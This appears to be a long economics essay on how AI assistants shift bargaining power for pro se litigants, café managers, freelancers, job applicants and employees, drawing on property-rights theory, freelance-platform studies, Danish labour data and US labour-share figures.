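Few of the legal problems that most poor people face reach federal court. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American cases, including evictions and debt cases, and people without lawyers in those courts are usually the ones being sued. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, makes this point in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), giving banks as an example of the opposing party.

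Assistants might help people sued for debt in state courts more than they help federal plaintiffs. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that more than 70% of debt suits ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. The collector can then use court officers to take part of the defendant's wages. A reply to a debt suit is much shorter than a federal complaint, and sending one can oblige the collector to prove that the debt is real and the amount correct. But there are no good figures yet on whether assistants have reduced defaults.

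Experiments with tenants give some idea of how much help with paperwork achieves. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (D. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy, 2013) studied people facing eviction in a Massachusetts court. All got some help preparing their papers, and a random group was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A companion study in a nearby housing court found no clear difference, perhaps because that court already did more to help tenants. Today's AI assistants offer much more than a form and a briefing, since a tenant can consult one at every step, but they still can't represent her in court.

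Landlords and debt collectors can use the same tools. Georgetown Law's essay cites evidence that companies already use AI to file debt suits in bulk, counting on defendants not to answer. AI drafting saves far more work for a collector that files thousands of nearly identical claims than for a debtor who answers one. Contract disputes drove a rise in state civil cases from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Court researchers don't know whether AI caused the increase.

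The Stanford team found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. To work around the problem with detectors, it calibrated them on filings that AI had almost certainly written, since they cited invented cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* notes that the figure excludes debt collection cases, so it doesn't measure AI use by debt collectors.

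### How courts and companies are responding

Courts have mostly responded by punishing mistakes. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) cites a count by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, of more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts sanctioned people for false material from AI, about 800 of them in the US. Lawyers are sanctioned too, and a federal court ordered one in Oregon to pay $109,700. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary is close to shelving its attempt to write general rules on AI. New York legislators have considered a bill to ban AI tools from giving legal advice, which would prevent some bad filings but also take the assistant away from people who have no other help.

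Some courts are trying to save judges' time. California judges are testing an AI assistant, and Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, warn that people won't know whether it is reviewing their case. Lynch, in *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*, describes a tool that could catch up to 10% of problematic judgments, which is still much better than checking by hand, and another that would direct people without lawyers to suitable help. Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges use AI, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the district judges, or to a new lower court. Either change would ease the shortage of judges' time, but a plaintiff with a good case might get a quicker and less careful reading.

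Companies can adapt more freely than courts can. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise assessing every such suit early and in the same way, to control costs while still answering fairly. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that mortgage companies' lawyers complain of a wave of suits with invented citations and long-discredited arguments. A company that sees the same argument fifty times can reuse its answer, and AI makes the first answer cheaper too. If that halved the $20,000 defence bill in the earlier example, the equal split would fall from $12,250 to $7,250. The former employee would still be better off than when she couldn't afford to sue, but her gain would be $5,000 smaller.

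## A café manager, her know-how and the owner of the premises

A former employee can sue only to enforce what a law or contract already promises her, and laws and contracts leave out much of a working relationship. No contract lists everything a café manager will learn about her regulars, or sets what that knowledge will be worth when she next discusses her pay with the café's owner. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete, and they use the property rights theory of the firm to explain who has the stronger position when the two sides bargain over what the contract left out.

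### What ownership adds to a contract

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. The book sells better than expected and the publisher wants another run, which the contract didn't mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. Both sides would profit, so they will probably agree, but a printer who owns the press can threaten to refuse, and so will get more of the profit than one who runs the publisher's press. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open about an asset the residual right of control, and they define ownership as holding that right.

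On this view, who owns the tools matters more than how people earn their money. An independent insurance agent owns his client list, while an employed agent uses a list the insurer owns. If the insurer owned the list and everything else the agent needed, Grossman and Hart would treat him as part of the insurer, even if he were labelled independent in his contract.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as simply the right to exclude others from an asset, and show how this gives the owner influence over people who need it. In their example, a chef on a yacht could spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a rich customer would value at 240. The skill is useless elsewhere because no other yachts sail nearby. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split gives him 80, so he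 doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the customer can easily replace the skipper, so the chef splits the 240 with the customer alone. He gets 120, which makes learning the cuisine worthwhile. He would also get 120 if he owned the yacht himself.

The chef pays for his training before the bargaining starts and can't get the money back if the bargaining goes badly. Ownership therefore affects both whether there is a gain and how the parties divide it.

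### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use this theory to ask who will own what once AI is very capable. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words.

The model has a headquarters and two managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each café consists of premises and local knowledge, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat and who can supply it. The premises earn nothing for anyone who lacks that knowledge. The parties first choose who will own the premises. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, and they divide the proceeds.

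In the model, it is always better for the manager to own the premises as long as her knowledge stays in her head. Ownership gives her more reason to invest, because what she learns about the neighbourhood will still earn her money if talks with headquarters break down. Headquarters has no more reason to invest if it owns the building, because it can't run the café without her.

AI can turn some of this knowledge into records that headquarters can own. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such habits in its sales data. Headquarters can then hold the premises and the knowledge together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership produces more in total whenever

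*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

The coordination gain, *λ*, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. If what she learns about iced drinks also helps the other café, *λ* might be 1.5. Local autonomy, *α*, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could obtain with her own premises and no headquarters. If *α* is 0.2, the coordination gain has to exceed 1.6. That threshold falls to 1 if she could earn nothing without the chain, and rises to 4 if she could do just as well alone.

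The 3 comes from the Shapley value, the rule for dividing the proceeds, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties might join the deal. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of them a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, since the two managers can't make a deal without headquarters. In one she joins second, after headquarters, and in two she joins last. Her solo earnings therefore count three times as much as her deal with headquarters alone, and she has solo earnings only if she owns the premises. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the premises, so central ownership can also be better somewhat below the threshold.

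Headquarters must also be able to use the records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people can consciously process only about 60 bits of information a second, and note that AI models can now take in hundreds or thousands of pages at once. If a chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, the coordination gain must exceed 6 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can handle all of them. This version assumes that coordination raises the value of effort equally in every café, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption.

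The condition compares total earnings, so it can hold even if the managers end up poorer. In the model, headquarters could buy a manager's premises at a price that leaves her no worse off. But most real café managers have never owned the premises, so they have nothing to sell. The model gives good reason to expect AI to favour central ownership where cafés gain a lot from coordination. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate *λ* or *α* for any actual business, so the model doesn't show how many businesses are like that.

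### From 50 to 5

In their slides for a workshop on the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) use a simpler version in which one local entrepreneur and one headquarters split equally whatever they gain by working together. The same rule shows what could happen to a manager who owns nothing.

Suppose the manager and the café's owner earn 100 a day together, and neither could earn anything without the other. Each gets 50. Then the owner installs an AI system that records the manager's orders, staff rotas and dealings with suppliers. Using those records, the owner could run the café with a new recruit and keep 90 after paying the recruit's wages. Keeping the manager now adds only 10, which they split equally, so she gets 5 and the owner gets 95. The café still earns 100 a day, and she does her job as well as before.

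She might have foreseen this. If learning the job costs her the equivalent of 30 a day, it is worth doing for a return of 50 but not for a return of 5, so she wouldn't have learned it and the owner would have had nothing to record. An owner who understood this would want to promise her a better share in advance, but it would be hard to define her know-how in a contract well enough for a court to enforce the promise.

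### Recording what workers know

Employers can now collect workers' know-how without trying to, because workers hand it over each time they correct an AI assistant. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) follow one such correction in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*. A customer-support worker rejects the assistant's reply and writes her own, granting an approved exception to a customer in financial hardship. The system logs both replies. A quality team turns hers into a model answer, and the company uses the pair to train the next version of the assistant. If she leaves, she keeps her know-how but loses access to the assistant she helped train, while the company keeps using it.

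Ekelhart and colleagues offer a framework and no new data, but they point to a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond that shows know-how spreading in this way. A company gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful ones. Productivity rose by 15% on average. According to an essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, it rose by 34% among novices and hardly at all among the most skilled. The people whose habits the assistant had learned gained least from it, and the gap between them and new recruits shrank. This made the experts easier to replace, even without an AI that could do the whole job.

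Ekelhart and colleagues propose that employers record who contributed what, and that departing workers be able to take their own prompts and worked examples with them. In the café, this would give the manager a copy of her know-how, but the owner would also have one and could still earn 90 without her. To get back to 50, she would need the power to withdraw it, which is what Hart and Moore mean by ownership. Deleting a file of her instructions is easy, but Ekelhart and colleagues point out that no reliable method exists for removing one person's contribution once a company has trained a model on it.

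Workers can also keep what they know to themselves. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a large online survey experiment in which full-time American workers chose to share less when told that monitoring data could train AI to copy their expertise. Giving each worker ownership of her own data would end the withholding but could leave all of them worse off. Suppose two managers know much the same things, so headquarters needs a record from only one of them. Each knows that her record will be worth almost nothing if the other sells first, so both sell cheaply. If the managers owned the data jointly, headquarters would have to bargain with them together.

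Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested whether people agree to share their know-how when asked. They gave 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources an hour of simulated work, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. Software then turned each person's answers and reasoning into reusable instructions. Of those asked whether human colleagues could use the instructions, 30 of 31 agreed. Of those asked whether AI systems could, 23 of 30 agreed, and their reasons had more to do with losing control and being replaced than with helping others.

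If one more person in the AI group had said yes, that difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the difference is. It is better evidence that most people will share their know-how when asked politely, even with AI. Many employers already own the logs, so they don't have to ask.

### Cookies, Walmart and a café in Stockholm

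Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence that information technology moves decisions to the centre predates modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and head-office staff decided what each shop would stock.

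Retail also became more concentrated. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. In the figures Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use, the share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They also cite research showing that companies investing more in information technology tend to grow larger.

Mrs. Fields is the closest match to the café example, because the company wanted managers to follow a plan instead of making one. But a cookie shop is unusually easy to standardise. The chain also lost heavily in 1988 and closed dozens of shops, though it had also expanded very fast. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because suburban growth, cheap imports and a more relaxed attitude to mergers also helped big chains, and large companies can better afford computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn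 that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. None of this evidence measures changes in the managers' pay.

A more direct test began in April 2026, when the startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Human baristas make the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited working memory, since the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted.

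Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost as much as the café took in, or more. The café faced both obstacles in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, missing local knowledge and limited processing capacity, so both still mattered in 2026. However, this is one café, with no comparable café run by a person, and plenty of new cafés lose money. A list of kitchen equipment would have prevented the egg order. For now, an owner who wants to replace an experienced manager would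 do better with a novice and a good system than with an AI alone.

### When headquarters' know-how flows outward

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. People are still better than AI at reading faces and handling objects, and rare situations leave few records for AI to learn from. Distance can also require local decisions, as with a rover on Mars. Laws on competition, data or professional licensing might limit central control, and people may want a human judge or coach. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect human advantages to shrink as AI improves. For a café manager the law probably matters most, since a rule on what an employer may record would protect her even if AI could learn everything she knows.

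The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that the important know-how is local. Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of the hard-to-record skill in a franchise belongs to the headquarters staff who handle marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' skills easy to copy, a café owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse her customers without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow from headquarters to the cafés, but reply that central ownership would still prevail where the cafés gain enough from coordination.

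Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. This is limited support for the claim that one person can replace a head office, because running a business takes more than good ideas. He has better support for expecting AI to spread widely, since AI assistants already have. He also mentions online platforms such as Shopify, which provide payments and logistics to small sellers who still make their own decisions. Amazon does the same for its sellers, but its fees show that a company providing coordination can charge a lot for it.

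Suppose the café's owner has recorded what the manager knows, while the manager has an AI assistant that can do what headquarters used to do for her. If she had her own premises, she could earn 90 a day before rent. Whether the assistant helps her depends on that rent.

| Situation | She could earn alone | Owner could earn alone | She gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only she has the know-how, and she has no premises | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
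| The owner has recorded her know-how | 0 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| She also has an assistant, and other premises rent for 40 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| She also has an assistant, but other premises rent for 90 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

At a rent of 40 she leaves and keeps 50. If the town has enough customers for two cafés, she and the owner earn 140 apart and would earn only 100 together, so the owner can't persuade her to stay. At a rent of 90 she would keep nothing from her own café, so she accepts 5 to stay. She is better off leaving at any rent below 80.

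The assistant itself may push up the rent. If it can teach her to run a café, it can teach other people too, and they will all need premises. Unless the town has plenty of empty shops, they will bid against each other until the rent takes nearly all of the 90, much as the owner of the village's only oven took the saving on flour.

Some companies already rely on property in this way. McDonald's owns or leases the sites of most of its restaurants and rents them to franchisees, who paid it about $9.8 billion in rent and $5.5 billion in royalties in 2023. Some of that rent is payment for the brand, because a franchisee can't rent the site without it. But a franchisee who used an assistant to learn everything that head office knows would still need another building if she left. Many franchise contracts also forbid a departing franchisee to open a similar restaurant nearby for a year or more. Courts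 often enforce these clauses, so she might have to move too far away for her regulars to follow.

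## Job applicants and employees who use AI

A café manager who can't afford her own premises can still look for another employer. Employers who haven't seen her work usually start by reading her written application, which a language model can now produce in seconds. Some of the best evidence on how this affects hiring comes from two large freelance websites, whose records show who won each job.

### What a tailored letter used to prove

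Anyone can claim to be good at a job, so the claim proves nothing. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence pointed out that an action can show that an applicant is good if it costs weak applicants more than strong ones. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Suppose a proposal that properly answers a job post takes $5 of a strong programmer's time and $20 of a weak one's, because the weak one has to look up half the terms. If sending it raises either one's expected earnings by $12, the strong programmer writes one, the weak programmer sends a standard letter, and the employer can tell them apart. If software writes the proposal for ten cents, both send one and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

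Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price, mostly between $30 and $250. They had a language model score how closely each proposal responded to the job post, and used click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a proposal scoring one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six) improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because they took more effort to write and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

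After language models spread, employers on a freelancing platform became much less willing to pay extra for freelancers who sent tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time to write.

Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to model the market and simulated it without proposals, so that employers could go only by price and by details such as ratings. In this simulation, freelancers in the top fifth for ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Freelancers' combined surplus fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time on writing. Employers' surplus rose by less than 1%, because they paid less but got worse work.

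Ratings were a poor substitute for the proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that an employer would value a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, but that the visible details explain only about 3% of differences in ability. Without proposals, employers therefore chose largely on price, and the strongest freelancers tend to charge more because taking on a job costs them more. In the bargaining formula, a strong freelancer who can't prove her ability becomes replaceable, even though her work has not got worse.

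The simulation covers only one effect of language models, in its most extreme form. It leaves out any help the models give freelancers with the coding itself, and it assumes that employers find no new way to judge ability.

### The first users and everyone else

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform from the applicant's side. On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com gave members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month a button that wrote a proposal for any job they were looking at. Employers couldn't see who had pressed it. Cui and colleagues compared members with and without the button, using 5 million applications for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

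Using the button raised an applicant's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 3.6 percentage points, an increase of about half over the usual rate of 7%. The estimate is uncertain, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The gain tapered off after two months, and the data were too noisy to show whether users also won more jobs.

Part of the gain was probably callbacks that other applicants would otherwise have received. Both groups were after the same jobs, so when a member with the button got a callback in place of someone without it, the comparison counted the change twice, as a gain for one and a loss for the other. The comparison therefore overstates how much the button helped its users.

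The results for the market as a whole were different. Members who had the button sent about 85% of applications, and the button wrote 17% of all letters. After its launch, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, which isn't surprising, since someone who needs one website built will hire one programmer no matter how good the other applicants' letters are. They regard this result as preliminary.

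Still, the button helped skilled people who write badly. The weakest writers improved their letters twice as much as the best writers did. Many of the site's users must be writing in a second language, and a programmer whose poor English had hidden her skill could now compete on that skill.

Software can make applications more informative. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton tested this in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online platform. A randomly chosen group got software that mostly corrected spelling and grammar. They were 8% more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied than other employers. Wiles and colleagues suggest that clear writing helps employers see abilities that applicants already have. Their software corrected what people had written about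 themselves, whereas the button on Freelancer.com wrote the whole letter.

AI's effect on hiring generally depends on which applicants it helps most. If it improves strong applicants' letters more than weak ones', the gap in quality widens and employers can choose more accurately. If it helps weak applicants most, the letters become more alike. Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernandez-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright set out this theory in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2024) and ran an experiment with job applications and startup pitches. The letters became more alike, and employers and investors became worse at picking out the best people. Employers in the experiment knew which applicants had used AI, but few real employers do.

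Cui and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite effect. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but better writers tended to edit for longer. When the same person spent one standard deviation longer editing, their chance of an offer was higher by about half the average rate. This doesn't prove that editing improves the chance of an offer, because people may edit most when a job suits them, which would produce the same pattern.

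Cover letters for ordinary jobs may matter less than proposals on a freelance site. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, describes two field experiments in which AI improved applicants' letters, especially the weak ones, but didn't get them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that don't influence recruiters much. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good letters written by people more highly.

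### Other ways to choose

After Freelancer.com added an AI tool for writing cover letters, employers there relied more on review scores, which are harder to fake. The correlation between a freelancer's review score and callbacks rose by 5%. This small shift favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have no reviews and could once win a first job with an unusually good letter.

AI also makes it cheaper to interview people. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, randomly assigning some to an interview with an AI voice agent and others to one with a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants who spoke to the AI got 12% more job offers and were more likely to stay for at least a month. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Employers who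 can no longer trust cover letters might therefore interview everyone, which would help applicants with unimpressive CVs. But applicants may learn to use assistants in remote interviews too.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, cite research by Xu and colleagues in which AI screening tools favoured CVs written by the same model that was screening them. An applicant could then do better or worse depending on which company's assistant she uses, for reasons unrelated to her ability.

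Siddiq and Zhang's own study raises a more serious worry for skilled workers, that employers may now care less about who is best. It follows 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, another large platform, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang trained a model to predict how much work each freelancer would get, using profile information such as education, work history, client reviews and hourly rate. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction before and after ChatGPT's release.

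In the kinds of freelance work most exposed to AI, the contribution of all skill signals fell by about 7.8% relative to work with no exposure, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. Freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, and clients moved towards cheaper freelancers. The effects were still growing when the study ended.

These percentages describe how well a profile predicts demand, not changes in pay. Siddiq and Zhang also collected the profiles only once, in March 2026, so they missed anyone who had closed an account by then, perhaps for lack of work. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), an earlier study of a freelance market by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost about 5% of their monthly earnings after the new tools came out, and that top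 freelancers lost at least as much as others.

Siddiq and Zhang argue that AI makes different people's work more alike, so clients have less reason to pay more for a better freelancer. Galdin and Silbert argue that clients can't tell who the better freelancer is. If they are right, she could win back her premium by offering a short paid trial, but a trial wouldn't help if a cheaper freelancer with an AI assistant does nearly as well. Siddiq and Zhang's data can't fully separate the two explanations, because AI also makes profiles easier to polish, and clients who had stopped trusting profiles would behave much like clients who saw less difference in quality.

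### Asking for more pay

Most people work for an employer who sees their work every day, so they have less need to prove themselves. But they often don't have a good idea of what other employers would pay them. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer compared German workers' beliefs with pay records. Workers who would have earned 10% more or less in their next best job expected a difference of only about 1%. When the researchers told some workers what similar workers earned, those workers adjusted their plans to look for another job or ask for a raise accordingly.

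An assistant can give anyone this information, find vacancies and draft the email to the boss. Workers are a better case for the optimists than the potato farmers of West Bengal, because a second employer within commuting distance may well want to hire them. A worker's current employer has no reason to match a better offer until she knows that she could get one.

Even a suggested salary can help applicants. Nina Roussille's *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (2024) examines Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers where candidates state the salary they want before companies make offers. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with similar CVs, and companies offered them 2.2% less. In 2018 the site began to fill in the requested salary for some candidates with the median offer to similar people. The gaps in requested and offered salaries disappeared, and women got as many offers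 as before.

Hired.com based its number on real offers, but a general assistant's may be a guess. For *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues asked several language models for salary advice, changing only the sex of the person asking. In one case, a model told a male medical specialist in Denver to ask for $400,000 and an otherwise identical woman to ask for $280,000. An employee who follows such advice could end up worse off than if she had asked a colleague.

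A tactic that works for one employee may also stop working when everyone uses it. Suppose ten people do the same job at one company. A $2,000 raise for one costs the company $2,000 if nobody else hears of it, but $20,000 if the other nine find out and get the same. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to refuse, and each employee knows it. Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson found signs of this in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2023). After US states passed laws protecting workers who ask about their colleagues' pay, wages fell by about 2%, and they fell least in occupations where individuals already had little bargaining power.

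AI assistants could strengthen or weaken workers' bargaining power. Information about pay at other companies strengthens a worker's threat to leave, while information about pay inside her own company makes any concession more expensive for her employer. But only about a third of American workers surveyed by Robert Hall and Alan Krueger (2012) had bargained over pay when they took their job. The rest had to accept or reject the offer as it stood, so knowing of a better job would help them only if they were willing to move.

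None of these studies followed employees who used an assistant's advice in a real pay negotiation. They make it plausible that the advice could raise pay by a few percent for a badly informed person whose skills are in demand, but less plausible that everyone could gain that much at once.

### An hour a week in Denmark

Employees can also use AI to do their jobs faster, which creates a gain for them and their employer to divide. Denmark is a good place to look for this gain because researchers can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They chose 11 occupations that seemed likely to be affected by AI chatbots, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers, and surveyed them in late 2023 and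 again in 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that 83% of workers had used a chatbot for work where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. Users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Yet the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation they studied, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 1% in either direction.

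"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" estimates that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain showed up in workers' earnings. Someone earning 400,000 kroner a year who became 3% more productive would get 360 to 840 kroner more, or at most about $130. An equal split under Nash's rule would have given the worker 6,000 kroner.

The result may have explanations other than workers' weak bargaining power. Pay in Denmark follows collective agreements and annual reviews, so a gain from 2023 might take years to reach salaries. Some workers may have spent the saved time on longer emails or breaks, leaving no extra output to share. Employers who don't know that a task now takes half as long can't cut hours or raise pay because of it. The result also gives pessimists little support, since workers who used chatbots didn't lose pay or hours either.

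However, the Danish data stop in 2024, when a chatbot could help with a paragraph or a short piece of code. Assistants can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so the data are a poor guide to the end of 2026.

An average over existing workers can also miss losses to people whom companies never hired. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed. Their comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, such as higher interest rates, but the size of the AI effect is uncertain because technology companies had also hired unusually many young people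 during the pandemic.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but that there were signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced people (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

### The American labour share

Pessimists often point to the share of income from American businesses outside farming that goes to workers. That share peaked at 66.2% in 1960. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 53.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and in the second quarter it fell to 52.8% (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

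Pay can rise while the labour share falls, because the share is, in effect, hourly pay divided by the value of what an hour of work produces. In the third quarter of 2026, US productivity rose by 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026, unit labour costs decline* (2026). These figures imply that hourly pay rose by about 2.9% before inflation. The labour share fell again unless businesses also cut their prices by at least 0.7%, which is unlikely.

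A broader measure has fallen too. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. This measure includes government and farms but excludes everything self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is lower than the narrower measure. A worker who used an assistant to go freelance would reduce it, even if she doubled her income.

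Most of the fall in the labour share came before AI assistants existed. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), and Phillips's chart shows it mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards. If it was in that range when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it has fallen by one to four points since, out of a total fall of about eleven. The starting figure comes from a 2017 publication, and statisticians have revised the series since, so these numbers are approximate.

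Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting after companies hired too many people in the pandemic, and investment in other equipment. On this account, AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer companies. Daco also sees no reason why workers' share of income should stop falling at 50%.

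Daco's argument is about timing and doesn't measure AI's contribution. The Danish result gives a rough idea of how much AI could have changed the labour share through workers' pay by 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out pay effects larger than 1% in the occupations where effects were most likely. Pay makes up a little over half of business income, so a 1% change in everyone's pay, with output unchanged, would move the labour share by about half a point. The effect may differ in the United States, but even one several times as large would explain only a small part of the fall in the US labour share since 2000.

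AI can also reduce the labour share without affecting anyone's pay. When a company makes a large profit on chips, total income rises and the workers' share of it falls. Data centres have a similar effect, because the measure counts the cost of replacing chips as income that didn't go to workers, and chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. So the AI boom might lower the labour share by another point while people who use assistants are doing better than before. The labour share measures how a whole economy divides its income, so it is a poor way to judge what an assistant does for the person using it.

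### A threat that nobody carries out

WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reports that Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, said in October 2026 that AI had not yet changed labour market trends. He said its potential to replace some kinds of workers could still weaken their bargaining power, hold down wages and reduce labour's share of income. The headline of iTnews' *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power* (2026) is less cautious and presents the effect on bargaining power as already happening.

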